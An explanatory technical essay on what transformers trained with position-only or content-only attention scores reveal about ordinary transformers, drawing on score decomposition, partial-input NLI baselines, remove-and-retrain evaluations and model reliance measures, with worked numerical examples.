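# What a Transformer Trained with Position-Only or Content-Only Attention Shows about an Ordinary One

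## Attention scores, position and content, and the two restrictions

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, by repeatedly passing information between its elements. Nearly all current language models are transformers. The information moves through an operation called attention, which uses a table of numbers, the attention scores, to set how much each element takes from each of the others. In an ordinary transformer, a score can depend on the content of the two elements (what they are), their positions (where they are in the sequence), and combinations of the two.

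Researchers sometimes train a new transformer from the start with attention scores that can depend only on position, or only on content, and check whether it still solves the task. It often does. Whether success with position alone shows that the ordinary transformer was also using position depends partly on what the restriction removes and what it leaves in place. To work that out, we need to know what happens inside a layer.

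### One layer, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary (512 numbers long in the original model). The embedding of "dog" is the same wherever "dog" occurs. To mark the order of the tokens, the model adds a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends only on the token's index in the sequence. The original model used fixed sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths for this. Learned encodings gave nearly identical results.

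Call the sum for the token at position $i$ $x_i$. The layer multiplies it by three learned matrices to produce a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$. The attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ is the dot product of the query of the one with the key of the other, scaled by the length $d$ of those vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing the results by their sum. The output for token $i$ is the average of all the values, using these weights. The queries and keys therefore determine how much each token contributes to the output, and the values determine what it contributes. Both restrictions limit the information available to the queries and keys. Position-only attention doesn't change the values,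 but content-only attention removes the positional encodings from the whole network, so the values lose them too. In practice, a layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs.

The layer does not replace $x_i$ with the result. It adds the result to $x_i$, and the connection that carries $x_i$ past the attention step for this purpose is the residual path. Because of it, a token's own embedding and encoding can survive into later layers. Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. The MLP works on each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position, so nothing crosses between tokens here. A second residual connection adds its output as well, and the finished vector goes into the next layer. The original model stacked six layers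 in this way. (Each layer also rescales its vectors, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Most of today's language models predict each token from those before it, so a position must not attend to later ones. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a causal mask prevents this by setting the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions a weight of zero.

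### The four terms of a score

At the input the two sources are still separate by construction. Write $x_i = c_i + p_i$, with $c_i$ for the token's embedding and $p_i$ for its positional encoding. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, multiplied out the score of the first layer. With $M = W_Q W_K^\top$ for short, it comes to

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left( c_i M c_j^\top + c_i M p_j^\top + p_i M c_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top \right)$$

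*DeBERTa* (2020), which presents a language model with a redesigned attention score, names the four parts: content-to-content, content-to-position, position-to-content and position-to-position. The content-to-content term can make a verb draw from nouns wherever they are, and the position-to-position term can make every token draw from its left-hand neighbour, whatever that neighbour is. The two cross terms are less intuitive. Kitaev and Klein (2018), in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*, give the example of a network in which the word "the" always attends to the fifth position in the sentence, which is a content-to-position rule. A position-to-content rule would make the first position always draw from a question mark.

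Researchers disagree about how much the cross terms matter. Kitaev and Klein thought they were of limited use and likely to cause overfitting. Ke and colleagues plotted all four terms for a trained BERT, a widely used language model of the time, and found the two cross terms close to uniform, so that they hardly favoured one token over another. But the *DeBERTa* paper argues that the position-to-content term is important. These last two findings are compatible, since Ke and colleagues looked at absolute positions (the fifth token) and *DeBERTa* uses relative ones (two tokens back). Position-only attention keeps only the last of the four terms and content-only attention only the first, so a solution that relies on a cross term can't be computed directly in either restricted model's scores.

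Ke and colleagues also point out that all four terms share the same matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. An unrestricted transformer must therefore use one $M$ for both content and position, while a position-only model uses it for position alone. The position-only model's position-position term need not resemble the ordinary model's, so the restricted model is not equivalent to an ordinary one with the other three terms removed.

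### Why the split is clean only at the first layer

After one layer, the vector at position $i$ is the original $c_i + p_i$ plus a weighted average of values from other tokens, plus the MLP's output for that sum. The values carry both the content and the position encodings of those other tokens, and the weights depend on both kinds of information too. Suppose the first layer makes each token attend to its left-hand neighbour. In "dog bites man", the vector for "bites" then holds something like "preceded by dog". This is a fact about content that the model obtained through position, so it doesn't clearly count as either one. Kitaev and Klein describe the two kinds of information in their parser as "intermingled throughout the network".

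One can still estimate a split in later layers. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, ran thousands of text sequences through trained models and averaged the vectors. Their positional part is the average at position $t$ over all sequences, minus the overall mean. Their context part is the average over all positions within one sequence, minus the same overall mean. The remainder is a residual. They use these estimates to write a four-part score for any layer, counting everything except the positional average as non-positional. The parts are statistical averages, whereas $c_i$ and $p_i$ at the input are exact. Song and Zhong report that the residual is not negligible and contains token-specific information. It also includes any interaction between position and content, so that interaction gets read as content.

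Many recent models do not allow the split even at the first layer, because they never add a positional vector. They use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. In the formula that *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (2026) sets out, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R(i)\,q_i)^\top (R(j)\,k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $R(i)$ is the rotation for position $i$. The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. Position here multiplies content, and there is no sum to expand. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, argue that the rotary scheme entangles the two, and that this can hurt performance when a task needs independent matches on each.

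### The two restrictions

In position-only attention the queries and keys come from the positional encodings and from nothing else. Let $P$ be the matrix whose rows are the encodings $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and $X$ the matrix of vectors entering the layer. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, define the table of attention weights as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left((P W_Q)(P W_K)^\top\right)$$

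and the output as $A X W_V$, so that the values still come from the layer's input. (They leave out the factor $\sqrt{d}$, which the learned matrices can absorb, and their positional transformer joins the residual to the attention output end to end where the ordinary design adds it.) Kitaev and Klein had trained a parser with the same kind of queries and keys in 2018. $P$ is the same at every layer while $W_Q$ and $W_K$ differ, so the pattern of attention can vary from layer to layer. For inputs of a given length it cannot vary from one input to the next.

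In content-only attention, the model receives no positional encoding, and the score formula is otherwise the ordinary one. The first-layer score is therefore $c_i M c_j^\top/\sqrt{d}$. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) notes that this score depends on the identities of the two tokens, not on their indices.

The position-only definition is stricter than the content-only one. Position-only attention computes scores from $P$ at every layer, so content can never affect them, however deep the network. Content-only attention leaves the position encodings out only at the start. Its later layers compute scores from the current $X$, and if another part of the network has written information about order into $X$, the scores can depend on it. A stricter version would compute scores from the original embeddings at each layer. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi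 and Aletras (2025) built a language model whose queries and keys come from those embeddings, but they were testing whether scores need up-to-date vectors, not trying to remove position.

Swapping the nouns in "dog bites man" shows which numbers can change under each restriction. This example follows only the token "bites", which stays in the middle, and assumes no causal mask. Its content scores are 2 towards "dog", 0 towards itself and 1 towards "man". Its position scores are 2 towards the first position, 0 towards the second and 1 towards the third. For simplicity, each value is a single number that depends only on the word: 1 for "dog", 0 for "bites" and 3 for "man". In the unrestricted rows, each score is the sum of the content and position scores, with the cross terms set to zero.

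| Attention | Sentence | Scores to positions 1, 2, 3 | Weights | Output at "bites" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-only | dog bites man | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.40 |
| Content-only | man bites dog | 1, 0, 2 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Position-only | dog bites man | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.40 |
| Position-only | man bites dog | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 2.24 |
| Unrestricted | dog bites man | 4, 0, 2 | 0.87, 0.02, 0.12 | 1.22 |
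| Unrestricted | man bites dog | 3, 0, 3 | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 1.95 |

Under content-only attention, each word keeps its score when the words change places, so the output at "bites" is the same for both sentences. Under position-only attention, the scores stay with the positions, but the output changes because the first and third positions now have different values. The output can therefore depend on content even when the scores do not.

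The content-only result holds for any sequence and any reordering, as *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) proves. If a permutation matrix $\Pi$ reorders the rows of $X$, the table of scores becomes $\Pi QK^\top \Pi^\top$ and the values become $\Pi V$. The softmax works row by row, so it preserves the reordering. When the attention weights multiply the values, the inner $\Pi^\top \Pi$ cancels, and the new output is the old output in the new order. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* extends this by induction to a stack of any depth. Without a mask, a content-only transformer of any depth therefore produces the same vector for "bites" in both sentences.

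The proof fails with a causal mask. Tsai and colleagues had shown by 2019 that causal attention lacks this symmetry, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) recounts. In the example, "bites" can attend only to itself and the word before it. Its output is 0.88 after "dog" and 2.19 after "man", although the scores between words have not changed.

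### Frozen weights and ablation after training

Two other interventions are easy to mistake for these restrictions. The first freezes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ at the random values they had before training. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) calls this variant Frozen-QK. Its scores still depend on the input, despite the phrase "random attention" in the title. Each score is still a product of two token vectors, so changing a word changes the score, and training can still shape the scores by changing the vectors that go into the frozen matrices. Freezing limits learning in one part of the model but removes neither position nor content from the scores.

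The same paper also describes MixiT, a model whose scores do ignore the input. MixiT replaces the whole matrix of attention weights with a fixed random table, so the weight from the second position to the first is the same for every sentence. In the terms used here, this is an extreme form of position-only attention, because the model cannot even learn the pattern. On a retrieval task where the model must return the partner of a given key from a list of up to 30 pairs, Frozen-QK reached 97% accuracy and MixiT 11%. Xue and colleagues have a variant whose scores also ignore the input. They feed one fixed sequence of random vectors through the network to produce the queries and keys, and take only the values from the text. The formula for the scores contains no positional encoding, yet the scores can differ only by position.

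The second intervention is test-time ablation, in which a researcher removes or replaces part of a trained model without training it further. Kitaev and Klein tried both retraining and ablation on their parser, which assigns a sentence its grammatical tree. They scored it by F1, a measure out of 100 of how well the predicted phrases match the correct ones. Training the parser with position-only attention from the start lowered F1 only slightly, from 92.67 to 92.40. For the ablation they used another version, with an F1 of 93.15, which keeps content and position in separate halves of every vector and so has no cross terms. Switching off content attention in this trained model lowered F1 to 90.84, while switching off position attention instead lowered it to 72.45.

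Losing content attention lowered the score by 0.27 points in the retraining experiment and by 2.31 in the ablation. The two experiments used different versions of the parser, so the gap is not a clean measurement, but one would expect a gap in this direction. During retraining, every other weight in the network adjusts to the restriction, so the embeddings, values and MLPs can take over work that the scores no longer do. After an ablation, those weights are still fitted to the missing signal. Retraining therefore tests what some model could do without the signal, while ablation tests what happens to this particular model when it loses it. Ablation also requires a part that can be switched off, which the separated parser had by design but an ordinary transformer lacks past its first layer.

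The distinction matters more because a task can have several solutions, so a restricted model that succeeds may not have found the one the ordinary model uses. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) shows that for a simple counting task several mechanisms coexist, each at its own local minimum of the training loss, a point from which small changes to the weights bring no improvement. A transformer trained on such a task could settle into any of them.

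## What a successful restricted model establishes, and what it leaves undecided

Suppose a researcher trains a position-only model on some task and it does as well as an ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer may still not be using position, since a task can have several solutions. To say what the result does establish, we need to separate four claims that are easy to confuse.

### Four claims about a signal

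Fix a task (a distribution of inputs with their correct answers), an architecture, and a level of accuracy that counts as solving the task. For position, the claims are:

- Sufficiency: at least one model whose attention scores depend only on position solves the task.
- Necessity: every model that solves the task has scores that depend on position.
- Reliance: this particular trained model's output changes when someone removes or alters position in its scores.
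- Typical reliance: most of the models that this training procedure produces, across different random starting weights and orderings of the data, rely on position.

The same four claims can be made about content. A researcher can show sufficiency with a single model of their choosing, but necessity is a claim about every model that works. Reliance is a claim about an already trained model, and typical reliance is a claim about a population of models, which researchers can sample only by training many of them.

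If a position-only model solves the task, then position in the attention scores is sufficient and content in them isn't necessary. This doesn't show that position is necessary, because a content-only model might succeed too. Nor does it show that the ordinary model relies on position, because the restricted model is trained without any of the ordinary model's weights, and the result would be the same whatever the ordinary model was doing.

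Even the sufficiency result has limits. Kitaev and Klein's position-only parser did slightly worse than the ordinary version, so it proves sufficiency only if that loss is acceptable. An ordinary transformer of the same size may also be unable to implement the restricted model's solution, because it doesn't get fresh positional encodings at every layer. Finally, the result covers only attention scores, and doesn't show that the whole network could do without content.

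### A task that position and content both solve

Consider sequences of ten tokens in which the answer is always the third token, and the third token always carries a marker that no other token has. One attention head has to put nearly all its weight on the answer. Let the answer's score be $a + b$, where $a$ comes from its position and $b$ from its marker, and let every other score be 0. The weight on the answer is then

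$$w = \frac{e^{a+b}}{e^{a+b} + 9}$$

A position-only model can solve this by learning $a = 8$, and a content-only model by learning $b = 8$. Both put 0.997 of the attention on the answer. An ordinary transformer can learn any mixture of the two. Only the sum $a + b$ affects $w$, so $(8,0)$, $(0,8)$ and $(4,4)$ fit the training data equally well, and adding more data of the same kind would not change that.

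The three settings behave differently under intervention. Removing position sets $a$ to 0, and removing the marker sets $b$ to 0. In a conflict input, the marker is on a different token, say the seventh, so the third token scores $a$ and the seventh scores $b$.

| Setting $(a, b)$ | Weight on answer, normal input | Position removed | Marker removed | Conflict input: third token | Conflict input: marked token |
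|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 0.997 | 0.10 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.0003 |
| (0, 8) | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
| (4, 4) | 0.997 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

A weight of 0.10 is an even share among ten tokens, so the head no longer picks out the answer. A model with the setting (8, 0) therefore relies entirely on position, even though the task doesn't need it. A position-only model solves the task, yet a model with the setting (0, 8) doesn't use position in its scores.

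The (4, 4) model is harder to interpret. With either signal removed, it still puts 0.86 on the answer and only about 0.016 on each of the other tokens. A researcher who checked only whether the right token ranked first would see no errors in either case, and might conclude that the model relied on neither signal. The weights show that it relies on both to some extent, and the conflict input shows this more clearly, because the two candidates tie.

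This toy model has only one head and no cross terms. But a larger model has more ways of combining position and content, so showing that one of them is sufficient for a task is probably no better evidence that an ordinary larger model relies on it.

### Models trained on part of the input

Researchers in language processing have had a very similar argument about models trained on part of the input, and in that case someone did test the ordinary models. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral) given a first sentence, the premise. In principle, this requires both sentences.

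Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, removed the premise from every training and test example in ten datasets and trained a neural classifier on what was left. On six of the ten, the classifier beat a baseline that always guessed the most common label. It reached 69.00% against the baseline's 34.28% on SNLI, a collection of more than half a million sentence pairs, and 55.52% against 35.45% on MultiNLI, which draws on more genres. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got about 67% and 53% on the same two datasets with a simple text classifier. They traced the success to the crowd workers who had read each premise and written a hypothesis for each label, because their wording (negation, for example) gave the label away.

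Hypotheses written by language models have the same problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 0.72 on SNLI and 0.88 on a set with hypotheses written by GPT-4.

These results show only that the hypothesis alone is enough for about 70% accuracy on SNLI. Many people took them to mean that ordinary models succeed through the same shortcut, and dismissed those models' performance. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer, on SNLI and got an accuracy of 0.70 when training on hypotheses alone and 0.91 when training on full pairs. They then took examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label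 changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, which had her walking an ox in a green field. The new premise put her on an ox in the middle of the Sahara.

These edits are conflict inputs, because a model that had learned only the shortcut would keep giving the old label. The full-input RoBERTa gave the new label for about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs, averaged over the six kinds of label change. It got about 75% on 300 edited examples from a related task, in which a further sentence strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. On the SNLI edits that changed the label from neutral to entailment, accuracy was only 42%, although Srikanth and Rudinger describe the results as consistently above 70%. Still, a model that ignored the premise could not have done this well overall, so the ordinary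 model was using the premise even though the hypothesis was sufficient for most of these examples.

That was one model on two closely related datasets. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a broader test and got a more mixed answer. They replaced the premise with one from a randomly chosen example, which should make the correct label neutral, and counted how often a model that had answered entailment or contradiction changed its answer. Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed in only 46.9% to 81.8% of cases, depending on the model, so here the suspicion about ordinary models was partly right. On SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, the partial-input result was far stronger, with a question-only model scoring 98.5%. Yet full-input models changed their answer in about 98% or more of the swaps. (Passing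 this test isn't proof of good reasoning. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that only looked for shared words would pass as well.)

A test that needs less compute is to take a model trained on both sentences and delete the premise when running it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT and RoBERTa then scored 35.5% and 35.2% on MultiNLI, no better than the 35.4% from always guessing the most common label, and takes this as a sign that they weren't exploiting the wording of the hypotheses. A much older kind of network trained on hypotheses alone reached 55.52%. But a model trained on pairs wasn't trained on inputs without a premise, and as Elazar and colleagues point out, its behaviour may only reflect how unfamiliar the input is. In their own swaps, RoBERTa kept its label in more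 than a quarter of cases on the same dataset, which suggests that this is part of the explanation.

A more recent finding complicates the sufficiency claim. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve large language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. GPT-5 scored 0.557 on a set of grade-school science questions, and all twelve models did well above chance. In three models' step-by-step reasoning, Balepur and colleagues found some shallow tricks, but also many cases where the model guessed the missing question and answered that. On the science set, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of the cases that ended in a correct answer and 9% of those that ended in a wrong one. The study didn't retrain the models, and it treats their written reasoning as only weak evidence,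 but a model trained with restricted attention might also recover information it wasn't given. If a content-only model recovers word order by some other route, its success shows that it didn't need to be given positional encodings, but not that its solution makes no use of order.

Restricted attention closely resembles hypothesis-only training, but hypothesis-only training removes the premise from the whole network, while position-only attention removes content only from the attention scores. A position-only model therefore has more ways to compensate, and its success is probably, if anything, weaker evidence about the ordinary model than the success of a hypothesis-only classifier was.

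### When a restricted model fails

A restricted model's failure is no easier to interpret. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI that a full-input model can solve trivially and a partial-input model can't solve. They added a code word to each sentence: A, C or E to the premise, and B, D or F to the hypothesis. When the premise had A, B meant entailment, D meant neutral and F meant contradiction. They shuffled these assignments for C and E so that each word on its own occurred equally often with every label. A model that receives only the premise or only the hypothesis can learn nothing from the code words, but a model that receives both can use them to get the right label without understanding either sentence.

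A milder version of this appears in the real data. A classifier based on BERT reached 70.10% accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 88.28% from the premise and hypothesis together. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.10% to 74.6%, so the model needed only one more word to solve about 15% of the examples that had seemed to need real inference. For instance, given "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the model correctly answered contradiction. In the training data, children near cameras are usually smiling.

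Suppose the answer is the only red token in the first half of a sequence, and the second half contains red tokens too. Attention scores based only on position can narrow the choice to the first half, and scores based only on colour can narrow it to the red tokens, but neither can single out the answer. An ordinary model could do so by adding a term for position to a term for colour, so if both restricted models failed, that would not show that the ordinary model was doing anything more elaborate.

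*SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, still draws the conclusion that Feng and colleagues warned against. It reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and infers that the dataset requires reasoning over both sentences. The scores are evidence against simple giveaways in the hypothesis, but they can't rule out giveaways that appear only when the two sentences are read together.

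A failure may also be due to the particular model tested. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on 400 legal multiple-choice questions that had passed a screening for whether the options alone reveal the answer. With the question text withheld and the models reasoning before they answered, Anthropic's Sonnet had an accuracy of 0.388 and R1 had 0.231. So when a restricted model fails, it's worth trying a larger one, or a different training run, before concluding that the signal is insufficient.

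### The range of reliance across good models

Statisticians have a way of stating the gap between what a task allows and what one model does. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a variable as a ratio of two losses, where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ with the variable scrambled}}{\text{loss of } f \text{ on the original data}}$$

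Scrambling a variable means giving each example the variable's value from another example. Model reliance ($MR$) is the ratio of the loss after scrambling to the loss before, so a ratio of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the loss. The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose loss is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of a reference model's. It is named after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest $MR$ in that set to the highest. If even the lowest value is large, the variable is necessary, because every good model in the class has to rely on it. If even the highest is small, no good model in the class relies on it much.

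On the position-3 task, models that do equally well on the training data differ widely in how much their loss rises when position is removed. The scrambling that Fisher and colleagues propose would have no effect here, because the marker is in the same place in every example, so we remove position by setting the position term to zero, and take the loss to be $-\ln w$. This raises the (8, 0) model's loss from 0.003 to 2.30, a ratio of about 760. The ratio is about 51 for the (4, 4) model and 1 for the (0, 8) model.

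In these terms, a successful restricted model gives one point in the range. A content-only model has a reliance of 1 on position in its scores, because its scores don't use position. If it belongs to the class and performs well enough, the range for position must extend down to 1, and position in the scores isn't necessary. A successful position-only model will usually have a much higher reliance on position. When both succeed, the range is wide, and the two experiments together give very little information about where the ordinary model falls.

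Real models can also differ in ways that their ordinary accuracy doesn't show. Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer T5-large on MultiNLI, and it changed its answer in 71.5% of the premise swaps. When they added swapped pairs to the training data, that figure rose to 99.7%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

Fisher and colleagues also discuss fitting one model with all the variables and another without the variable of interest, then comparing their losses, which is essentially how one compares an ordinary transformer with a restricted one. They call the result algorithm reliance, because the two models share a fitting procedure, and note that it doesn't measure how much either model relies on the variable. Their better alternative is not yet practical here, because they give methods for computing the range for linear and kernel models but leave neural networks as an open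 problem.

### Removing features and retraining

Image researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to evaluate explanations of neural networks. Many methods are meant to identify the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. One way to check them is to erase those pixels and see whether accuracy falls, but the erased images look unlike anything in the training data, and that alone might cause the fall. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It replaces the top-ranked pixels with a constant colour in both the training and the test images, trains a new network from scratch, and measures that network's accuracy.

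A control experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, shows how much retraining matters. Researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the images. A network trained on the original images scored 76.68% on those but only 0.5% on the altered ones, while networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. A tenth of the pixels was therefore enough for most of the accuracy, but only for networks trained on the altered images.

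Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose explanation they are testing. If accuracy falls after retraining, they argue, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels didn't matter to that network or other pixels carried the same information. A successful restricted transformer is ambiguous in the same way, because its accuracy doesn't fall either. In the position-3 task, one could remove the marker, retrain, and get 0.997 again, even if the original model had used only the marker.

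Critics doubt that even a fall in accuracy shows much about the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so it indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a given model uses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) makes this objection precise by proving that an explanation's ROAR score can improve even when the explanation loses all its information about the model. For example, suppose the input is two random bits and the label is the first bit. If an explanation reports which bit the model uses, ROAR will sometimes remove the second bit, and the retrained model can still predict the label from the first. A rule that always removes the first bit gets a better score, even though it doesn't depend on the model.

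Their experiments support this. On photographs of birds, a retrained model reached 71% accuracy after half of each image was removed as randomly scattered pixels, but only 28% after half was removed as a single random rectangle. Neither way of choosing pixels depends on any model, so the difference must come from the images. Blurring the explanations, which can't add information about the model, improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

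Some researchers want to repair the retraining method. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proposes removing the lowest-ranked features first and comparing the result with the usual order, because features that an explanation marks as counting against a prediction can leave accuracy unexpectedly high after retraining. This may give fairer rankings of explanations, but it still involves training a new model. The objection that retraining measures the data matters only for questions about what a model relies on, since whether a signal suffices is itself a question about what the data allow.

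### The case for the inference

It is still reasonable to treat a successful restricted model as evidence about the ordinary one. If a position-only model does as well as the ordinary transformer, it removes a common argument, that the transformer's attention must compare the content of tokens because it solves a task that seems to require this. Poliak and colleagues recommended hypothesis-only models for a similar purpose, as a stronger baseline than guessing the most common label. Anyone who still favours the more complex mechanism now needs evidence other than accuracy.

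Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the ordinary model's scores ignore content. How strongly a position-only model's success supports $H$ depends on $q$, the probability that it would succeed even if $H$ were false. If $H$ is true, the position-only model should almost certainly succeed, barring trouble in training, so by Bayes' rule its success multiplies the odds of $H$ by about $1/q$. Suppose, for illustration, that $H$ starts with a probability of 30%. Success raises this to 68% if $q$ is 0.2, but only to 35% if $q$ is 0.8.

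Much therefore depends on $q$, the rate at which restricted models succeed when the ordinary model is doing something else. Nobody seems to have measured $q$ for attention, but there is reason to think it is often high, because many tasks contain redundant signals and the rest of the network can compensate for restricted scores. The results of Elazar and colleagues are consistent with this. When partial-input models did little better than guessing the most common label, full-input models were nearly always sensitive to the whole input. When partial-input models did well, some full-input models were sensitive to the whole input and others were not. A strong partial-input result was therefore a good reason to examine the full-input model more closely, but it did not reliably predict whether that model was sensitive to the whole input.

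The restricted model also makes the ordinary model easier to examine, because it provides a specific hypothesis to test. In the position-3 task, if the ordinary model uses the position-only solution, it will keep 0.997 of its attention on the third token when the marker moves to the seventh. If the weight on the third token is 0.47 instead, the ordinary model is using both signals. If the weight is close to zero, the position-only solution does not describe the ordinary model, however well that solution performs the task.

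## How a position-only model still computes with content

A position-only model can succeed even when the ordinary model compares the content of tokens, because its values, residual path and MLP still have access to content. It is called compensation when these parts do what the restricted attention scores can't. The more capacity a network has to compensate, the weaker its success is as evidence about how the ordinary model works.

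### What fixed scores leave free

Let $a_{ij}$ be the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. In a position-only model, this is a constant for all inputs of a given length. Leaving out the rescaling step, a layer computes

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V, \qquad x_i' = y_i + \mathrm{MLP}(y_i)$$

The attention-weighted sum brings in content from other tokens, and the residual path keeps the current token's own content. The MLP receives both together, so its output can depend on how they compare, for example on whether the tokens are the same word.

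For this to work, the MLP must be able to distinguish the incoming content from the token's own. If a network just added the two embeddings, "man" with "dog" on its left would give the same sum as "dog" with "man" on its left. The value matrix $W_V$ can prevent this by rescaling the incoming content or writing it into coordinates that the token's own embedding doesn't use. The end-to-end joining in Back de Luca and colleagues' design serves the same purpose.

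In a position-only transformer, the MLPs have to do all the comparing of tokens. Because the attention weights are constant, $y_i$ is a linear function of the layer's input vectors, and a stack of linear functions is still linear. Without its MLPs, the model could compute fixed weighted sums of its token vectors, but at no depth could it multiply two tokens or pick out the smaller. An ordinary transformer can do some of this inside attention, because each score is a product of two tokens' vectors.

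### Two solutions for adjacent pairs

Shin and Matzinger (2025), in *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention*, built small transformers by hand to see whether attention or the MLP does the comparing. In their task, each token is the grammatical category of a word, and the network must output a number that depends on the token and its left neighbour. In the simplest version, the output is the two categories written side by side. For the sequence (1, 3, 2, 2), the correct outputs from the second position onwards are 13, 32 and 22.

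Each token's vector has two halves, one for its category and one for its position. Each half is all zeros except for a single 1, so with four categories, category 3 is (0, 0, 1, 0). The networks have one layer and no softmax, so the attention scores multiply the values directly.

The most obvious solution uses position-only scores. Each token gives its left neighbour a score of 2 and every other token a score of 0, and the values carry only the category. At the third position, the attention output is (0, 0, 2, 0), the neighbour's category doubled. The residual path adds the token's own category, (0, 1, 0, 0), to give (0, 1, 2, 0). The doubling preserves the order of the two categories, since a 2 followed by a 3 would have given (0, 2, 1, 0). An MLP then converts this vector into the right output. Shin and Matzinger give it one hidden unit for each possible pair, or $N^2$ units for $N$ categories.

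They also found a cheaper positional solution, in which the value matrix contains the whole table of answers. The left neighbour at the third position has category 3, so its value is the row of answers for pairs that begin with 3, namely 31, 32, 33 and 34. The token's own category now only has to select one of the four. The residual path adds 100 to the entry for that category, a bias subtracts 100 from every entry, and a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes everything except the selected answer. (Any number larger than the largest answer would do in place of 100.)

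Another of their solutions uses content for the scores. The table of answers now sits in the query and key matrices, so the score between any two tokens is the answer for that pair, whether or not they are adjacent. The values carry only positions, and each one names the position to the right of the token that sends it. The attention output is then a list of answers sorted by position, and the residual path uses the token's own position to select the one that came from its left neighbour. This is how the two solutions arrive at 32 for the third token:

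| Step at the third position | Scores from position | Scores from content |
|---|---|---|
| Scores towards positions 1 to 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 12, 32, 22, 22 |
| What each value carries | Answers for pairs beginning with its category | Its position plus one |
| Attention output | 31, 32, 33, 34 | 0, 12, 32, 22 |
| Entry to which the residual path adds 100 | Second (own category) | Third (own position) |
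| After subtracting 100 and applying the ReLU | 0, 32, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 32, 0 |

Shin and Matzinger prove that these two solutions always give the same output, which they found astonishing. Write $T$ for the table of answers and $c_i$ for the category half of token $i$. Both networks compute

$$\text{answer}_i = c_{i-1}\, T\, c_i^\top$$

The positional model puts $T$ in the value matrix and uses position to find $c_{i-1}$. The model with content scores puts $T$ in the scores, computes the product for every pair, and then uses position to discard the unneeded pairs.

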